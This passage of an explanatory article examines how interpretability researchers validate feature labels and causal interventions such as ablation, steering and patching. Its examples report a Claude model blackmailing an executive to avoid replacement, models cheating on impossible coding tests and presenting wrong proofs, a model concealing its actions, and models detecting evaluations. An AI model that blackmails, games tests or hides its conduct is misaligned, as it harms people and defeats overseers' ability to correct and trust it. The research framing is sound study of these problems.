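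The descriptions also agreed well with the labels of sparse autoencoder features. But the descriptions are often more specific than the labels, so this agreement can't confirm all their details. A feature for Korean history can support a description that mentions Korean history, but not one that names a particular king.

The researchers had most difficulty checking claims that a model suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on test questions than in ordinary use, and usually less often when the researchers rewrote the questions to be more realistic. These mentions also rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. On one coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated such awareness for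 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

All three results fit the label "suspects a test", but Šekrst and Geld argue that they would equally fit a state that represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. In one set of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the researchers' method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests. So the subject of testing alone can trigger the measure, even when nobody is testing the model. A more informative comparison would use exam-like questions from real users and tests that look like ordinary requests.

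### When the methods share a fault or disagree

Methods that look different can share a vocabulary. Claude wrote the summaries used to start the verbaliser's training, both parts of the autoencoder began as copies of the model under study, and language models write most labels for autoencoder features. A preference for topics over grammar, like that of the human raters, could therefore affect all of these methods.

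Methods can also disagree because one of them has a limited vocabulary. Network dissection matched one neuron in InceptionV1 most closely with cats, but researchers who inspected it thought it detected whiskers pointing left. Network dissection can only assign labels from a fixed list of concepts, so it may have measured the match accurately and still given the wrong label because the list had nothing closer.

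A failed test doesn't necessarily refute a label. Suppose right labels pass each test 75% of the time and wrong ones 15%, so a pass again favours the label by 5 to 1. A failure counts against it by 85 to 25, or 3.4 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, two passes and one failure give odds of about 1.8 to 1 that the label is right, but researchers would have to find out why one test failed before relying on the label.

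It can be hard to tell why two methods disagree. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's answers did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attributed the gap partly to sampling only 50 tokens from each long answer. But descriptions of the tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. The verbaliser may have missed it, the information may have been in another layer, or the model may have written the words without representing the suspicion in the way the researchers expected.

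## Testing whether the network uses the concept

Even a perfect description of Claude's activations would not be enough to determine whether a suspicion of being tested changed what Claude wrote. To find out, researchers have to change the activations. A component's *causal role* is the effect its activation has on the output. Researchers look for it by running the same input twice, once normally and once with the component's activation altered, and comparing the outputs.

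A difference between the two outputs can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role for this reason. For example, unplugging a router stops a streamed film from playing, but "films" would be the wrong label for the router.

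### Three ways to change an activation

Suppose x is the list of activations in one layer, d is the direction of a feature, and f(x) is the feature's activation. Researchers can give the feature a new activation a, and leave everything else in the layer alone, by replacing x with

x′ = x + (a − f(x))·d

The network then carries on from x′ as usual. Ablation, steering and patching differ in where a comes from.

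In ablation, researchers set a to zero, or sometimes to the feature's average. To set an activation of 4 to zero, they subtract 4·d. In steering, they choose a themselves and often make it much higher than any text would. In *activation patching*, they copy a from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with landmarks. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps the model retrieve a landmark's location.

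The formula also preserves the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Some researchers instead replace x with the autoencoder's approximation. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the measured effect then includes damage from the approximation, and they recommend comparing each edit with an equally large edit to something else.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever either of two features is active. Each feature is sufficient for refusal, but if both are active, ablating one changes nothing. If refusal instead requires both features, ablating either one prevents it, and steering one does nothing while the other is inactive. Researchers can also use patching to test sufficiency, by copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it, or necessity,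 by copying in the other direction. All these results hold only for the inputs and changes the researchers tried.

Networks can also compensate for an ablation. Hu and colleagues cite research in which later parts of a language model partly made up for the loss of an earlier part, by an amount that varied between inputs. They compare this with zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disturbs other regions that depend on the silenced one. So if an ablation has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component, and a large effect may partly come from disruption to other parts of the network.

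### A feature for more than deception

Suppose researchers ablate a feature labelled "deception" and give the model 100 prompts for each of four tasks. As a control, they make an equally large change to an unrelated feature. The invented figures below are the number of prompts on which the model did what the prompt asked.

| Task | No change | "Deception" ablated | Unrelated feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
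| Tell a convincing lie | 80 | 30 | 78 |
| Write a short story | 90 | 40 | 89 |
| Answer a factual question | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Summarise an article | 92 | 91 | 90 |

With the ablation, the model produces 50 fewer stories as well as 50 fewer lies, so the label "deception" is too narrow. The first row alone looks like excellent evidence for the label because it leaves out the stories. The last two rows show that the ablation didn't simply damage the model, and the last column shows that a change of this size is usually harmless. This tests discriminant validity using outputs instead of activations.

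The label "making things up" would fit the table better, and it leads to a new prediction. People can deceive with true statements, like a seller who mentions that a car has had only one owner but not that the owner was a taxi firm. If the feature is for making things up, ablating it should leave the model able to mislead people this way. However, nobody would have looked for a broader label without the row for stories, and a person had to think of including that row.

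### Responding to a concept and producing it

A label based on the inputs that activate a component may describe those inputs correctly but not the component's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. Together, these two findings suggest that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither finding suggests alone.

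They compared labels based on activating examples with labels based on outputs. To make the output-based labels, they either calculated which words a feature's direction favours or amplified the feature and recorded which words became more likely. To test a label against the output, they amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A language model was given the label and the three sets of texts and had to choose the set that matched, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

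Labels based on outputs generally did better on this test, and labels based on activating examples did better at predicting activations. The gaps were often 15 to 30 percentage points. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the labels based on activating examples passed the test on inputs, compared with 71.2% of those based on favoured words. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

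Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 features where both had passed their tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Both labels in an unrelated pair may still be right, since both passed their tests and a feature may respond to one thing and produce another.

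Output labels also helped the researchers find inputs that activate "dead" features, which had not been active on any text in a large collection. The researchers wrote prompts using the words that each feature made more likely. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in another type of layer.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. For each feature, they first listed the twenty words that its direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the top word on the list becomes when they force the feature to be highly active after the neutral phrase "In my experience,". Few of the 6,800 features they tested in two Gemma 2 models scored highly on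 both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

One early feature responded to "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate steering didn't make the model write about anything primary, while strong steering made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature favoured the word "hair" and had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0. With moderate steering, the model described a girl whose hair was a mess. Someone who labelled this feature from its most activating words would have had no reason to mention hair.

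The distinction matters in practice because people often choose features to steer by looking at what activates them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by activation statistics alone gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and reached 0.546 on a steering benchmark, compared with the 0.191 that earlier researchers had reported for autoencoder features. Only part of this improvement came from the selection, since their method scored 0.293 without it. In a later layer, the selection raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

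### Directions for 171 emotions

Researchers can also start with labels and look for matching directions. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* described a study that did this with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about a character experiencing each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and extracted the pattern characteristic of each word. Each pattern, which they call an emotion vector, is a direction in the sense used here.

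The researchers first checked what activates the vectors. In a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. In another test, a user told the model that they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the dose in the message changed, so the vectors were not just responding to emotional language.

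They then steered the model. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs over a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering with "angry" also raised it, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the activation of "nervous" increased blackmail too.

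The results were similar for programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. When the researchers lowered "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they raised "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning was composed and methodical, so someone reading the text would have missed what the steering had changed.

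The vectors also affected the model's preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, some appealing and some repugnant, and offered them to the model in pairs. Steering with a vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

These experiments are good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that the labels are correct. The method returns a direction for any word that someone can write stories about, so having a direction for "desperate" doesn't show that the model has a separate representation of desperation. Stories about desperate people are also about people running out of options. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) gives the alternative explanation that the model represents situations, and that the vectors detect these because people describe situations in emotional terms.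 The "desperate" vector might then represent something like "few options left". Steering with it would have the same effect on blackmail under either explanation.

Peiris draws on Anthropic's report about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, the vectors for "paranoia" and the trait "perfectionist" both made destructive actions less likely. Only paranoia is an emotion, but both fit a situation that calls for care. When the model attempted an impossible proof, the "desperate" vector became less active after the model settled on a trivial trick, and the "satisfied" vector became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this odd if the vectors represent emotions. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, so this evidence doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations.

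Anthropic used other methods to analyse episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, and Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during those episodes. If the vectors were inactive while features for concealment were active, monitoring emotions would miss an important kind of misbehaviour, but "desperate" could still be the right label for its vector when that vector is active. A more direct test of the label would separate the emotion from the situation. Someone could write one story about a climber who calmly accepts that there is no way down, and another about a man who panics over a lost key although he has a spare in his pocket. A vector for desperation should be more active for the man, and a vector for having few options should be more active for the climber.

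*Do LLMs “Feel”?* used input texts without emotion words and guided the model to express different emotions, so emotional wording in those texts could not explain differences in the activations.

The blackmail results also show why researchers should make predictions before they see the results. An angry person might blackmail someone or expose them publicly, so either result seems to fit the label "angry" afterwards. If the researchers had predicted that anger would always increase blackmail, the results under strong steering would have counted against that prediction.

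### Activations outside the normal range

Steering can put a network into a state that no text would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common intervention methods move activations outside their natural distribution. They also note that some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15.

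Even values copied from ordinary runs can have this effect. Suppose a layer has two neurons and all its natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural activations, copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the natural range.

Grant and colleagues argue that this is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, and misleading if it activates a route that the network does not otherwise use. How much it matters also depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to stop a model from blackmailing people does not need the method to imitate a natural state. But a label is usually a claim about what the component does on ordinary inputs, so researchers should at least check whether the effect appears within the component's normal range. They should also try several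 steering strengths. If Anthropic had only tried strong steering, it might have missed that moderate steering towards anger increases blackmail.

### The right answer by the wrong route

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how patching can produce exactly the expected answer for the wrong reason. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

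The output is therefore always x, which comes from the third number. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

Suppose researchers patch from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along a direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The first number differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two numbers. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch alters the second number, which is always 0 in normal operation, but the result makes it look as if the researchers have found where the network stores its input.

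The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands some milk to somebody, so the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in one layer so that patching it would make the model treat the names as if they were in the opposite order. The patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. Yet patching the whole layer strengthened that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the patch's effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main stream of activations passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before and 127.5% after.

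Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that even the direction that really carries the signal in the tiny network fails the check. After the same removal, the patch changes the network's output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. They also point out that, despite the 46.7% effect, the patched GPT-2 chose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the larger figure because several components often contribute to the same task, and three effects of that size would together change the answer.

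The reply shows that failing the check doesn't prove an illusion, but it doesn't explain why one direction had a large effect when the whole layer did not. That difference is a good reason to doubt a label for the direction, because anyone who trains a direction to produce a given answer will probably find one that does.

It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody knows the correct route in a real model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden routes in four language models. These routes were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. When they trained directions to change whether a model wrote "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of the successful patches relied mainly on the planted routes, except where they had disguised the routes by keeping every neuron within its normal range.

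In the same task, patches that worked through a planted route were often closer to natural activations than other successful patches, so measuring that distance didn't expose them. A more effective test was to hold every later neuron within its range on ordinary inputs and see how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well unless the route was disguised.

Liu and Chen then applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one grammatical task, but only when they prevented the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Training a direction can easily exploit a hidden route if one exists, but the test found little sign of this in more ordinary experiments on these models. The test could still have missed disguised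 routes.

### Maps that fit any network

Researchers sometimes claim that a network carries out a whole algorithm, such as "find the repeated name, then choose the other one". To test this, they look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then change the activations that correspond to one variable and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

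*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm fits every network that performs the task, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. In the paper's experiments, complex maps reached 100% accuracy on the task with Mary and John even in language models with random weights, which can't perform the task, so the structure had come from the map.

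Restricting the map avoids this. Linear maps, which can only rotate and mix activations, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. In the experiments, however, the maps were accurate on held-out examples. Labels for autoencoder features are less vulnerable because each feature is a single direction that training found without using the desired answer. But these experiments do not prove the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions.

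### How far a causal claim extends

Researchers seldom state such assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Eight of the ten relied wholly or partly on a good score, such as a large effect from ablation, instead of explaining why the score supported the claim. For patching, the unstated assumptions include that the patch does not activate a dormant route and that the measured output captures the behaviour being studied.

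Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the audit doesn't show how common the problem is. In a larger audit, two people rated 30 papers from their titles and abstracts. They agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed in only 57% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.26. Other researchers can see what to test when a paper states its assumptions, though stating them doesn't make them true.

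Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of claim. For refusal, the first is that some activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. The second is that changing those activations changes how often it refuses. The third is about a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it granted. Evidence for one kind does not establish the next. A label that predicts activations on new text supports only the first kind of claim, although people often read it as a claim about what the feature does.

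Steering supports the second kind of claim, but only for conditions like those in the experiment. A direction that makes a model refuse a set of harmful requests may still fail on a new trick for getting round refusals, and the model may have other ways to refuse. A result is more likely to generalize if researchers varied the things that could matter. Joshi and colleagues give the example that no amount of data can separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Desperation and having few options left are also inseparable if they always change together.

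### Judging the changed output

Someone still has to decide whether the changed output shows the concept. In the invented table, someone had to judge which lies were convincing and which texts counted as stories. A judge who knows which outputs came from the ablated model can favour the label as much as a labeller who sees the activations can. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduced this problem by having the judge choose between three sets of texts without being told which feature had produced each set. Their judge was a language model, so the result still depended on how that model applied the concept.

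In their first experiments, Arad and colleagues measured the effect of steering without a judge, by counting how often the steered text contained any of the feature's twenty favoured words. A text that only repeats "hair" would score very well, so they excluded settings that produced more than three such words per text on average, and took fluency into account when choosing how strongly to steer. But because the words came from the feature's own direction, the count can show only that steering produces the words that direction favours. A person still has to decide whether those words amount to the concept of hair.

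For some labels, researchers can specify the expected effect in advance and measure it without using the concept. A program can check whether a model answers "Paris" or "Rome". In one of Anthropic's programming tasks, the model had to add up lists of numbers and found a shortcut that worked only because the test lists had a special property. Researchers could detect the cheating by running the model's program on other lists, without deciding whether the model seemed desperate.

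Such a measure is harder to find for deception. Researchers could ask questions with known answers, give the model a reason to mislead, and count the false answers. This requires no human judgement, but the count would miss the car seller's misleading remark about "one owner". A broader measure would include it, but someone would have to read each answer and decide whether it was misleading.
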